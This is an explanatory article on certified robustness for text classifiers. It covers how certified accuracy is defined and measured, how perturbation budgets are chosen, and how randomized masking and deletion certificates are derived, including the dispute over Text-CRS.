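# Certified accuracy for text models: how it is measured and why its definitions differ

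## What certified accuracy measures

Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier gets right and for which a proof shows that no change within a stated limit can alter its answer. It is used for classifiers that may face deliberate tampering. Researchers first applied it to image recognition and later to text classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative or detect spam. Unlike ordinary accuracy, which covers only the original test texts, it also covers every altered version within the limit, and there are usually far too many of those to run through the model.

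### One altered letter

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. One classifier correctly labelled "you've seen them a million times" as negative, but labelled it positive when "seen" was misspelt as "sern". An *adversarial example* is an input like this misspelt sentence, changed so slightly that a human reader would still give it the original label but the model does not.

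Whether a sentence is safe depends on the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make to it. In this experiment the budget was three typos, each replacing a letter with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. (Other papers measure the budget in words, edits of any kind or distances between word vectors.) The example sentence has 26 letters, so it has 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. A computer can try them all. If none changes a correct answer, the search proves that the sentence is safe within that budget.

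Checking every version soon becomes impractical. With the same three typos, the worst case in that test set has 1,436,026 versions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker swap every word of a film review for a similar word and counted a median of $10^{31}$ versions per review. A usable proof has to cover all the versions without checking each one. A *certificate* is a proof that the model's prediction on one input stays the same for every change within a budget. The input's *certified radius* is the largest budget for which a certificate holds.

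*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from spam filtering. An attack program fooled an undefended filter by inserting two words into a spam message. The paper's own filter returned "spam" with a certified radius of 3 word insertions, deletions or substitutions. The clean and altered messages are two edits apart, within that radius, so the filter must give both the same label.

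### The score and its curve

A certificate concerns one text, and a score for the model comes from counting over a test set. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the test texts, $y_i$ for the correct label of $x_i$, $g$ for the classifier and $R(x_i)$ for the certified radius at $x_i$. The standard definition of certified accuracy at budget $r$ is then

$$\mathrm{CertAcc}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = y_i]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R(x_i) \ge r]$$

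where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A text counts only if both factors are 1. (Some papers use variants of this rule.)

Suppose a test set holds ten reviews. The classifier gets eight right, with certified radii of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 words, and two wrong, with radii of 0 and 4. Certified accuracy is 80% at $r=0$, 60% at $r=1$, 40% at $r=2$, 20% at $r=3$, 10% at $r=4$ and $r=5$, and zero at larger radii. The misclassified review with a radius of 4 never counts, because its certificate, though valid, guarantees that the model gives the same wrong answer when up to four words change.

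Papers usually plot these values as a curve against $r$. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered texts, because every radius is at least zero (models that may refuse to answer complicate this a little). The curve never rises as $r$ increases, because a text that counts at $r=3$ has a radius of at least 3 and so also counts at $r=2$.

Certified accuracy can fall steeply as the attacker's edit budget grows. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports 38.80% on AG-News, a set of news stories in four topics, when the attacker may make one edit, and 13.93% with two edits. A certified accuracy quoted without its budget therefore means very little.

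### Between the proof and the attack

A user of the model would most like to know its true robust accuracy at $r$, which is the share of test texts that the model gets right in every version within the budget. The direct way to find it is exhaustive search, which is mostly infeasible. Researchers can instead compute certified accuracy, which lies below the true figure, and attacked accuracy, which lies above it. Attacked accuracy is the share of texts that the model still gets right after particular attack programs have tried to make it fail.

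$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}$$

The ordering follows from what happens to a single text. If the model is right and a certificate holds at $r$, the model is right on every version within $r$, so no attack that keeps to $r$ can succeed. But a model can be right on every version within $r$ without a certificate, and an attack can fail even if the model is wrong on some version within $r$.

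How far attacked accuracy can sit above the truth is visible in the typo experiment, where the budget was small enough for Huang, Stanforth and colleagues to search exhaustively. They compared four ways of training the same kind of classifier, with up to three typos per sentence and an attack program called HotFlip:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
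| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| On adversarial examples from HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| To make certificates easy to obtain | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training on HotFlip's own adversarial examples gives the highest attacked accuracy. But for about two thirds of the sentences the model still classifies correctly under attack, HotFlip missed an altered version that the model gets wrong, such as the one with "sern". The model in the last row has about five points lower clean accuracy but is nearly three times as robust.

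A wide gap between true robust accuracy and attacked accuracy means the attack was weak, which can happen simply because it ran out of time. Huang, Marchant and colleagues gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted a timeout as a failed attack. On SatNews, a set of long articles for detecting unreliable news, every run of an attack called Clare against their smoothed model timed out, so the attacked accuracy was 93.2%, the same as the clean accuracy. An attack that misspells words reduced the same model's accuracy to 81.8%.

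The gap between certified and true robust accuracy comes from loose proofs. The 2019 papers on typos and word swaps both used interval bound propagation. This method represents the altered versions of a sentence as lists of numbers, encloses them all in a region, and computes upper and lower limits for that region layer by layer through the network. The region also contains many points that correspond to no sentence. If the limits can't rule out that one of these points changes the answer, the certificate fails, even though no attacker could submit that point. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found these bounds generally loose, except on networks they had trained to keep them tight.

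Exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists for each input, avoid this problem but require a lot of computation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that none had scaled beyond moderately sized networks. The practical alternative is a conservative method, which either proves that an input is safe or leaves it uncertified, and may leave an input uncertified even when no harmful change exists.

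A text without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated how far a word's vector can move before the prediction changes. For the same texts, they proved a lower bound on that distance and found an upper bound by searching for replacements that change the prediction. In their illustration, "strange" can safely be replaced with "odd", which lies within the lower bound. "Timeless" lies between the two bounds, so they had neither proved that it was safe nor shown that it changes the prediction.

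The gap between the lower and upper bounds can be very large. For film-review classifiers using one common set of word vectors, the average lower bound was 0.018 of the widest possible distance and the average upper bound was 0.951. The true gap is probably smaller, since the upper bound was set to the full distance whenever the search found nothing, but the effect of most replacements was still unknown.

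A model can be given a certified accuracy of zero without being tested. *Text-CRS* (2023) lists 0% for two earlier methods, SAFER and CISS, against attacks such as reordering words. The proofs behind those methods cover only substitutions, so they cannot certify any prediction against reordering, however well the models would perform on reordered text.

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 90%, an attacked accuracy of 85% and a certified accuracy of 60%. It gets 10% of the texts wrong without any attack, an attack breaks another 5%, and 60% are provably safe. The remaining 25% survive this attack but aren't certified, so true robust accuracy is between 60% and 85%. A certified accuracy of 60% therefore doesn't mean that an attacker would succeed on the other 40%.

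Certified accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed attacked accuracy only when both are measured on the same model and texts with the same budget. An attack that exceeds the budget can push attacked accuracy below certified accuracy without invalidating the proofs. The denominators must also match. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on defences against word substitution, measures accuracy under attack on 1,000 test texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model with 80% clean accuracy still classifies 75% of such texts correctly under attack, its attacked accuracy over the whole test set is 60%, and only that figure is comparable with a certified accuracy computed by the standard formula.

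*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves, under a mild assumption about the data, that certified accuracy is a lower bound on expected accuracy against any attacker who keeps to the budget. The proof concerns certified accuracy over the whole population of inputs, but researchers can measure it only on a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sample averages, bounds the sampling error. With 1,000 test texts, the population figure is at most about four points below the measured one, at 95% confidence.

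### From pixels to words

Certified accuracy comes from work on images. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) defined it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* as the fraction of a test set on which predictions are both correct and certifiably robust up to a threshold, and plotted it against that threshold. They called it a standard metric and cited earlier defences that used it. Their contribution was to certify larger models, which they did by injecting random noise into the network. Their large photograph classifier had 59% certified accuracy against changes of Euclidean length below 0.09, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

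Cohen and colleagues turned the noise idea into *randomized smoothing*, the procedure that text papers later adapted. It starts with any model, called the *base classifier*. To classify an image, the procedure makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to every pixel of every copy, and uses the base classifier to label each copy. The resulting model, the *smoothed classifier*, returns the most frequent label. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier.

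The certificate rests on how little a small change can do to the vote. Shifting the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the winning label can lose only a limited share of the copies. Let $p$ be the top-class probability, the chance that the base classifier gives the winning label on a random noisy copy, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. If $p$ is above one half, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

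$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a vote of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a vote of 99% gives 0.58. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, in the two-class case, nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone, since some base classifier with the same $p$ would change its answer just outside. The actual network need not be that worst case, so a tight formula can still understate how robust a given model is.

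Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound on $p$ is only about 0.99993, which caps the radius at roughly $3.8\sigma$. Their photograph classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Because of the cap, its certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero past a radius of about 0.95, whether or not any attack works there.

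The arithmetic used for images does not transfer directly to words. A pixel is a number, so adding a little noise to it gives another pixel, but adding 0.3 to the word "seen" is meaningless. Images in a data set also have a fixed size, so the Euclidean distance between any two can be calculated. Inserting one word into a sentence shifts every later word by one place, so the original and edited sentences cannot be compared position by position.

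Adding the noise to the word vectors instead would produce a certificate that covers a ball in vector space. But an attacker replaces whole words, and the new word's vector may lie far outside the ball. La Malfa and colleagues point out that the ball also includes texts that make no sense. A short distance between vectors doesn't guarantee a similar meaning either. When vectors are based on the contexts in which words appear, "good" and "bad" can be close together because they appear in the same phrases.

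Text researchers have therefore mostly kept the vote but replaced the noise with other random changes, such as hiding random words, deleting random words or swapping words for random synonyms. For each method, they have had to work out a new limit on how far an attacker's change can shift the vote.

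## Choosing the perturbation budget for text

Researchers have to decide how to count an attacker's change before they can limit how far it shifts the vote. Papers on text use several budgets, and a radius of 2 can be a much stronger guarantee under one than under another.

### One review under three budgets

Take the eight-word review "the film was good but far too long".

A *synonym list* gives the allowed replacements for each word, such as "movie" for "film", "fine" for "good" and "lengthy" for "long". Researchers fix the list before the attack. The attacker can use only replacements from the list, but is often allowed to replace every word in the text at once.

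*Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. A Hamming budget of $r$ lets the attacker replace any $r$ words with any other words in the vocabulary.

*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The two texts can have different lengths.

| Altered review | Within the synonym list? | Hamming distance | Edit distance |
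|---|---|---|---|
| the movie was fine but far too lengthy | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| the film was bad but far too long | No | 1 | 1 |
| the film was not good but far too long | No | Undefined | 1 |
| the film was good but too long | No | Undefined | 1 |
| honestly the film was good but far too | No | 8 | 2 |

Every text that differs from the original by $r$ substitutions is also at most $r$ edits away, so a certificate for $r$ edits also covers $r$ substitutions.

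The reverse does not hold. Suppose a classifier has a Hamming certificate of 3 for the review, and the attacker adds "not" before "good". The new text has nine words, so the certificate does not apply to it. Padding the original with a blank to match the new length hardly helps, because every later word has shifted and six of the nine positions now differ. Huang and colleagues point out in *CERT-ED* that a single inserted word voids any certificate of this kind, and published attack programs such as Clare and BAE-I insert words. Words can also shift when the two texts have the same length. In the last row of the table, the attacker has added one word at the front and dropped one at the end, and all eight positions differ.

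An edit budget can also allow only some of the three operations, which can change the radius a great deal. The *CERT-ED* classifier takes a vote over copies of the text with random words deleted. Suppose it deletes each word with probability 90%, and the winning class leads the runner-up by 90 percentage points. By the paper's formulas, the certificate then covers any 5 edits. If only insertions into the original text are allowed, the radius rises to 6, and if only deletions are allowed, it rises to 21. With substitutions alone, the radius is still 5. Substitution is the most damaging edit in the proof, so covering insertions and deletions as well does not reduce this method's radius.

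A broader budget is not always better, because it may include edits that change the correct label. If "good" became "bad" or "not good", a person would probably relabel the review, but a certificate for one edit guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas the signs of fake news tend to be spread over a whole article. A later paper, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A good synonym list avoids most of this problem, but it excludes all insertions and deletions, including harmless ones such as adding "honestly".

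### Word vectors, reordering and the Text-CRS dispute

*Text-CRS* aims to cover four operations: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It represents a text as a row of $n$ slots, each holding one word vector or, if unused, a blank. An attack can change the vectors, move them to other slots, or do both, and each kind of change has its own limit.

| Operation | What the limit counts | What a sample radius means, according to *Text-CRS* |
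|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Ranks on the synonym lists, added over all words | 200 in a 50-word text: each word can become any of its four nearest synonyms |
| Reordering | Places moved, added over all words | 100: the moves add up to less than 100 |
| Insertion | Places moved, and Euclidean change in the vectors | 2 for the vector change, with a BERT model: about 11% of random insertions drawn from the 50 nearest words |
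| Deletion | Places moved, and number of words blanked | 2 for the blanked words: up to two words can go |

These limits rank changes differently from Hamming distance. Swapping "good" and "long" in the review moves each word four places, for a total of 8, while swapping two neighbouring words gives a total of 2. Both swaps have a Hamming distance of 2. The synonym limit counts replacements with more distant synonyms as larger changes. In an example from *Text-CRS*, replacing "good" with "excellent" counts as 1 and replacing it with "admirable" counts as 4.

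In Appendix F of *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues dispute the claims about insertion and deletion. They calculate how large the limits would have to be to cover any $r$ insertions or any $r$ deletions, and conclude that the certificates do not cover even one insertion or deletion in texts longer than two words.

The argument turns on how much movement a deletion causes. *Text-CRS* models a deletion by blanking the word and then moving the blank to the end of the row. Suppose the attacker deletes the first $r$ words of a text that fills all $n$ slots. Each of the $r$ blanks moves $n-r$ places to reach the end, and each of the $n-r$ remaining words moves $r$ places forward. The total is

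$$r(n-r) + (n-r)r = 2r(n-r)$$

The certificate allows much less than this. *Text-CRS* limits movement to $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes and $\lambda$ grows with how widely the smoothing shuffles the words. For insertion and deletion, it shuffles the whole text, so $\lambda$ equals $n$. Since $p_A - p_B$ is at most 1, the limit is at most $n$. Deleting the first word requires movement of $2(n-1)$, which exceeds $n$ in any text longer than two words. In the eight-word review, deleting "the" requires movement of 14, but the limit is at most 8. In a 40-word text, the deletion requires 78 and the limit is at most 40.

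The stated certificate covers any change that stays within both of its limits, including some deletions. Deleting the word in position $j$ of a full row requires a total movement of $2(n-j)$, so deletions nearer the end require less. With a unanimous vote, the movement limit for the review would allow the attacker to delete any one of its last four words but none of the first four. Huang and colleagues assume the worst case, a text with no padding blanks. If the same review sat in a row of 100 slots, deleting "the" would still require a movement of only 14, because the new blank need only move to the end of the words, and the limit could be as high as 100. The derivation therefore shows only that the certificate fails to cover arbitrary deletions in texts that fill the row, not in every text of three words or more.

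The deletion certificate may also be stronger than its stated limit. To combine its two limits, *Text-CRS* uses the fact that a full random shuffle produces the same mixture of word orders whatever order the text started in. That would mean no reordering by the attacker can affect the vote, and deleting a word should count only as blanking one word, wherever it stood. *Text-CRS* nevertheless keeps the movement limit as a condition of its deletion theorem. Dropping that limit would answer the objection, but only for a classifier that ignores word order and so cannot tell "good but far too long" from "long but far too good". That may be acceptable for sorting news by topic, and *Text-CRS* found that shuffling reduced its BERT models' accuracy only slightly.

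This defence doesn't work for insertion. An inserted word can be any word, so its vector can be as far from the one it replaces as any two vectors in the vocabulary are from each other. Huang and colleagues note that the vector radii reported in *Text-CRS* are all smaller than that distance. An arbitrary insertion would exceed the vector limit even if movement didn't count against the budget. The 11% figure in the table supports this, since it means that most random insertions fall outside the radius even among the 50 nearest words.

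*Text-CRS* came out before *CERT-ED* and does not address the objection. *AdaptDel* repeats it, saying that such certificates "typically fail" to cover edits of any size, but its four authors also wrote *CERT-ED*, so this is not an independent check. On AG-News, *Text-CRS* reports certified accuracies of up to 94.6% for deletion and 93.6% for insertion with a BERT model, but *CERT-ED* leaves the method out of its comparisons because it considers the method's radius in edits to be zero. Appendix F does not challenge the certificates for synonym substitution and reordering.

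### Bytes, characters, tokens and words

A budget of one edit can mean one byte, one character, one word or one *subword token*, the fragment of a word that most language models take as input. Huang and colleagues allow the unit of an attacker's edit to differ from the unit of the model's input. Their classifier takes subword tokens as input, but in their experiments an edit changes one whitespace word, a string of characters between two spaces. Setting the unit to characters instead would give a certificate against typos.

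The relative size of attacks depends on whether edits are counted in words or characters. Replacing "good" with "excellent" is one word edit but nine character edits, because the two words share no letters. Misspelling "film" as "filn" is one edit in either unit. Splitting "film" into "fi lm" takes one character edit, adding the space, but two word edits, replacing "film" with "fi" and adding "lm".

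A single character edit amounts to at most two word edits. A radius of 4 word edits therefore covers any 2 character edits, or any 4 if the attacker doesn't change any spaces. The reverse conversion is much less useful. A certificate for 4 character edits covers replacing "good" with "fine" but not with "excellent". Subword edits are harder to convert because a tokenizer may split a misspelt word into several tokens, so one typo can count as several edits.

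The best unit depends on what an attacker can change. In malware detection, where the input is a program file, *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) allows edits to single bytes or to larger chunks such as whole machine instructions. Attackers who want the program to keep working are likely to edit whole instructions. Counting in instructions can also give a tighter certificate, because the certificate doesn't have to cover edits to only part of an instruction.

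### Radius and text length

*RS-Del* also reports a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, which sounds far stronger than any result for text. The figure is for a smoothed version of MalConv, a well-known malware detector that reads raw bytes. Certifying each file took on the order of a thousand model queries. Huang and colleagues estimate that checking every altered file would take more than $10^{308}$ queries, roughly the number of ways to fill 128 bytes at fixed positions.

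Whether 128 bytes is a large budget depends on the file's length. It is an eighth of a 1,024-byte file, but about 0.013% of a million-byte file. In English text, 128 bytes is about twenty words, or half of a typical AG-News item. The film review is only 34 bytes long. A classifier with a certified radius of 128 for that review would have to give the same answer to every text of up to 128 bytes, since an attacker could overwrite the whole review and add more.

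Radii for ordinary text have the same problem on a smaller scale. The table gives the median certified radius of the *CERT-ED* classifier on five data sets, with the deletion rate that Huang and colleagues highlight for each. The last column is the radius divided by the average length.

| Data set | Average length (words) | Median certified radius (edits) | Share of average length |
|---|---|---|---|
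| AG-News (news topics) | 37.8 | 2 | 5.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231.2 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228.2 | 6 | 2.6% |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 269.9 | 6 | 2.2% |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 384.8 | 8 | 2.1% |

SatNews has the best guarantee and AG-News ties for the worst when the radius is measured as a count, but AG-News is best by a wide margin when it is measured as a share of the text. That share differs by a factor of six between the two data sets with a median radius of 2.

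A percentage budget makes long and short texts more comparable, but it allows very different numbers of edits. A budget of 5% allows 19 edits in an average SatNews article and one in an average AG-News item. In the eight-word review it allows 0.4 of an edit, which must be rounded to zero or one word. A count makes sense when each edit takes the attacker effort. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues defend edit distance on these grounds, since many malware attacks make a series of small changes and the distance grows roughly in line with the number of steps. A percentage makes more sense when the concern is how different the text looks to a reader, who may overlook five odd words in a long article but not in a headline.

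Neither scale removes the effect of length on the classifier itself. Longer texts usually survive more random deletion because enough words remain to identify the class. Huang and colleagues use this in *AdaptDel* by deleting a larger share of the words from longer texts, and they report certified accuracy separately for each length quartile of the test set. In the results they show for spam and Yelp reviews, certified accuracy is higher for longer texts. The average radius for a data set can therefore be large even when the guarantees for its short texts are weak.

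### Counting the texts a certificate covers

Radii under different budgets are not directly comparable, so Huang and colleagues also compare certificates by *certified cardinality*, the number of texts that a certificate covers. For a text of $n$ words, a vocabulary of $V$ words and up to $r$ substitutions, it is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}(V-1)^i$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $i$ words change, and each of those words has $V-1$ possible replacements.

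With a vocabulary of 50,265 and a radius of 2, an attacker can choose from about $1.97 \times 10^{12}$ versions of a 40-word text, or about $10^{12.3}$. Nearly all of these have two substitutions, because there are 780 pairs of positions and $50{,}264^2$ ways to fill each pair. Another $40 \times 50{,}264$, or about two million, have one substitution, and the remaining one is the unaltered text.

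If the budget allows any two edits, the total for the same text rises to about $8 \times 10^{12}$, because the attacker can also insert two words, or insert one and replace another. Exact counts for edit distance take a lot of computation, so *CERT-ED* uses a lower bound that is typically about ten times too small. Even with this underestimate, its certificates cover more texts than those of RanMASK, an earlier method that hides random words and certifies only substitutions. On AG-News, both have a median radius of 2, but the median number of texts covered is $10^{12.65}$ for *CERT-ED* and $10^{12.25}$ for RanMASK. On SatNews, *CERT-ED* covers up to $10^{10}$ times as many texts at the same certified accuracy.

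Such large ratios can correspond to only a few more edits. In the *CERT-ED* results for spam, the median count is about $10^{21}$ at a median radius of 3, $10^{39}$ at 6 and $10^{67}$ at 10, so each further edit multiplies it by a factor of one to ten million. *AdaptDel* reports improvements of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median count, which at that rate is four or five more edits.

The count also depends on the assumed vocabulary. The figure of 50,265 is the number of subword tokens in RoBERTa, the language model Huang and colleagues use, although their attacker edits whitespace-separated words and could type any string. Doubling the vocabulary would quadruple the count for a two-substitution certificate without changing the guarantee. The count grows with text length too. Two substitutions give $10^{12.3}$ texts for 40 words and about $10^{14.3}$ for 385, even though they change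 a much smaller share of the longer text.

Most of the texts in the count are also nonsense, because two words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 rarely fit into a sentence. Such texts are useless to someone who wants to fool a reader as well as a classifier. Covering them is still somewhat useful against spammers, who may not mind a few meaningless words in a message. But the count gives "the film was carburettor but far too long" the same weight as a fluent paraphrase, and also includes texts such as "the film was bad but far too long", where the classifier should change its answer.

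A narrow budget can even contain more texts than a broad one. If each word in a 40-word text has five listed synonyms and the attacker can replace every word, there are $6^{40}$ possible versions, or about $10^{31}$. Only about $10^{12.3}$ texts are within two arbitrary substitutions. Yet a certificate for all $10^{31}$ versions would not cover replacing a single word with one that isn't listed.

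## Computing the certified radius of one text by random masking or deletion

Randomized smoothing works on text if the few words an attacker changes are unlikely to appear in a random sample. Hiding most of the text is one way to achieve this. If each sample shows only four words out of forty, most samples will leave out a single altered word, and the classifier's output on those samples will stay the same.

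Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a certificate of this kind for images in which the attacker may change a limited number of pixels. Zeng and colleagues later adapted it to words and called it RanMASK, as Huang and colleagues note in *CERT-ED*. The proof is the same for words as for pixels.

### The masking certificate

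Each random sample of an $n$-word text keeps $k$ words, with every set of $k$ positions equally likely, and replaces each of the others with a placeholder. With $k = 3$, "the film was good but far too long" might become "\_ film \_ good \_ \_ too \_". The base classifier labels each sample, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label over all possible choices of positions.

Now suppose an attacker replaces $d$ words. Keep the same $k$ positions in the original text and in the altered one. If none of those positions holds a changed word, the two samples are identical, so the base classifier must give them the same label. Only samples that contain a changed word can switch. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose the positions, and $\binom{n-d}{k}$ of them avoid every changed word, so the share of samples that can switch is

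$$D(d) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

No class probability can move by more than $D(d)$. Let $p$ be the top-class probability on the original text. In the worst case every sample that can switch was a vote for the winner and becomes a vote for another class, which leaves the winner with $p - D(d)$. The answer is therefore safe against any $d$ substitutions when

$$p - D(d) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

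The certified radius is the largest $d$ for which this holds. The argument requires no information about the base classifier except $p$, so it applies to a language model of any size. It also holds regardless of which words the attacker changes or what the attacker changes them to.

For a 40-word text with four words kept, which is a masking rate of 90%, the numbers are:

| Words changed | Share of samples that can switch, $D(d)$ | Top-class probability needed |
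|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | above 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.19 | above 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.28 | above 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.36 | above 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.43 | above 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.49 | above 0.993 |
| 7 | 0.55 | impossible |

A top-class probability of 0.95 certifies five changed words. A probability of 1, meaning that the base classifier gives the same label on every possible sample, certifies only six. With seven changed words, more than half of the samples contain at least one of them, and the proof must cover the worst case, in which the classifier could label all of those samples differently.

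This ceiling depends on the masking rate and barely on the text's length. A 400-word text with 40 words kept also has a ceiling of six. Raising the ceiling requires masking a larger share of the words. Keeping two words out of 40 instead of four would raise it to 11, but the base classifier would then have to recognise the class from two words.

When there are more than two classes, comparing the winner with one half can waste information. The attacker has to lift some rival above the winner, and each switched sample takes at most one vote from the winner and gives at most one to that rival. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, the answer is safe when

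$$p_1 - D(d) > p_2 + D(d)$$

Suppose a news classifier with four topics gives 0.70 to the leading topic and 0.10 to each of the others. The comparison with one half requires $D(d)$ below 0.20 and certifies two words, while the runner-up form requires only $D(d)$ below 0.30 and certifies three. With only two classes, the two conditions are identical.

Levine and Feizi point out that, because the probabilities are estimates, the runner-up form needs the bounds for all the classes to hold at once, which makes each bound looser. They used the comparison with one half in their experiments.

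On MNIST images of handwritten digits, random masking that kept 45 of the 784 pixels certified a median of 8 changed pixels, out of a maximum possible 11 at that setting. A method from the same year that used random noise instead of masking had a median of 4. On ImageNet photographs, the medians were 16 for masking and 1 for noise. A likely reason is that masked pixels are marked as hidden, while pixels changed by noise cannot be reliably distinguished from genuine ones.

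Levine and Feizi trained their base classifier on masked images that kept the same number of pixels as at test time. The proof doesn't require this, but a classifier that has never seen a mostly blank input will often label it wrongly, and the resulting low $p$ gives a small radius or none.

### The deletion certificate

The masking argument fails for insertions because a masked sample has the same length as the text it came from. Adding "not" to the review makes its samples nine positions long, so none of them can equal an eight-position sample of the original.

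Deleting the hidden words instead of leaving placeholders solves this. The sample "\_ film \_ good \_ \_ too \_" becomes "film good too", which can also come from "the film was not good but far too long" when "not" is among the deleted words.

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues delete each word independently with a fixed probability, the deletion rate $p_{\text{del}}$. A classifier smoothed only with deletions can also be certified against other kinds of edits, because the random changes only have to make the samples from two nearby texts look much alike, not resemble the attacker's changes. Huang and colleagues describe a version of the opposite assumption, that such a classifier can be certified only against deletions, as a misconception.

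The proof measures that similarity using the *longest common subsequence* of the two texts, the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the review and the version with "not" added, this subsequence is all eight words of the original. If "bad" replaces "good", it is the other seven words.

Let the original contain $a$ words outside the common subsequence and the altered text $b$ such words. Random deletion removes all $a$ words from the original with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,a}$ and all $b$ words from the altered text with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,b}$. In both cases, what remains is a random selection from the common subsequence, made at the same rate. These samples have the same distribution for both texts, so the base classifier gives any label as often for one text as for the other. Let $q$ be the winning label's share of the votes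 on these samples.

The original text's votes for the winner come partly from these shared samples and partly from the rest. The rest make up $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,a}$ of all samples, so even if every one of them votes for the winner, the shared samples must still supply at least

$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,a}\,q \;\ge\; p_1 - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,a}$$

For the altered text, the proof assumes that no sample outside the shared part votes for the winner. The winner's probability there is then at least

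$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,b}\,q \;\ge\; p_{\text{del}}^{\,b-a}\left(p_1 - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,a}\right)$$

The same reasoning in the other direction limits the runner-up to at most $p_{\text{del}}^{\,b-a}\,p_2 + 1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,b}$.

Take a 40-word review that includes the phrase "the film was good", with a deletion rate of 0.9, a top-class probability of 0.95 and a runner-up at 0.05. One edit can do the following:

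| Edit | $a$ | $b$ | Winner's probability, at least | Runner-up's probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "good" with "bad" | 1 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| Insert "not" before "good" | 0 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.145 |
| Delete "good" | 1 | 0 | 0.944 | 0.056 |

Substitution does the most damage because it leaves an unshared word in both texts. An insertion leaves one only in the altered text, and a deletion only in the original. Huang and colleagues prove that the same holds for larger budgets: of all the ways to spend $r$ edits, $r$ substitutions give the lowest bound. A certificate for any mix of edits therefore only has to survive that case, with $a = b = r$. The winner keeps at least $p_1 - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the runner-up has at most $p_2 + 1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the largest $r$ that keeps the winner in front is

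$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} \frac{2 + p_2 - p_1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the formula in *CERT-ED*, where Huang and colleagues added the runner-up to the earlier certificate. With scores of 0.95 and 0.05 the fraction is 0.55. Since $0.9^5$ is 0.59 and $0.9^6$ is 0.53, the radius is 5 edits.

For substitutions, this is the masking certificate with $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,d}$ in place of $D(d)$. At a deletion rate of 0.9, $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,d}$ is 0.41 for five changed words and 0.47 for six, compared with 0.43 and 0.49 under masking. The masking values are slightly higher because masking always keeps exactly four words, so hiding one changed word makes the others slightly more likely to be kept. Deletion removes each word independently, so it doesn't have this effect.

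Deletion also makes the samples shorter, and the base classifier reads short texts faster. Huang and colleagues measured a threefold speedup over RanMASK.

Unlike the Gaussian bound for images, this bound is not tight. The standard tool for a tight bound is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about telling two probability distributions apart, but Huang and colleagues judged it intractable for edit distance. Their bound is looser than it needs to be when words repeat. If the attacker inserts a second "good", a sample that keeps the inserted word might also have come from the original text, but the proof still counts its vote as lost.

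### How close real models come to the ceiling

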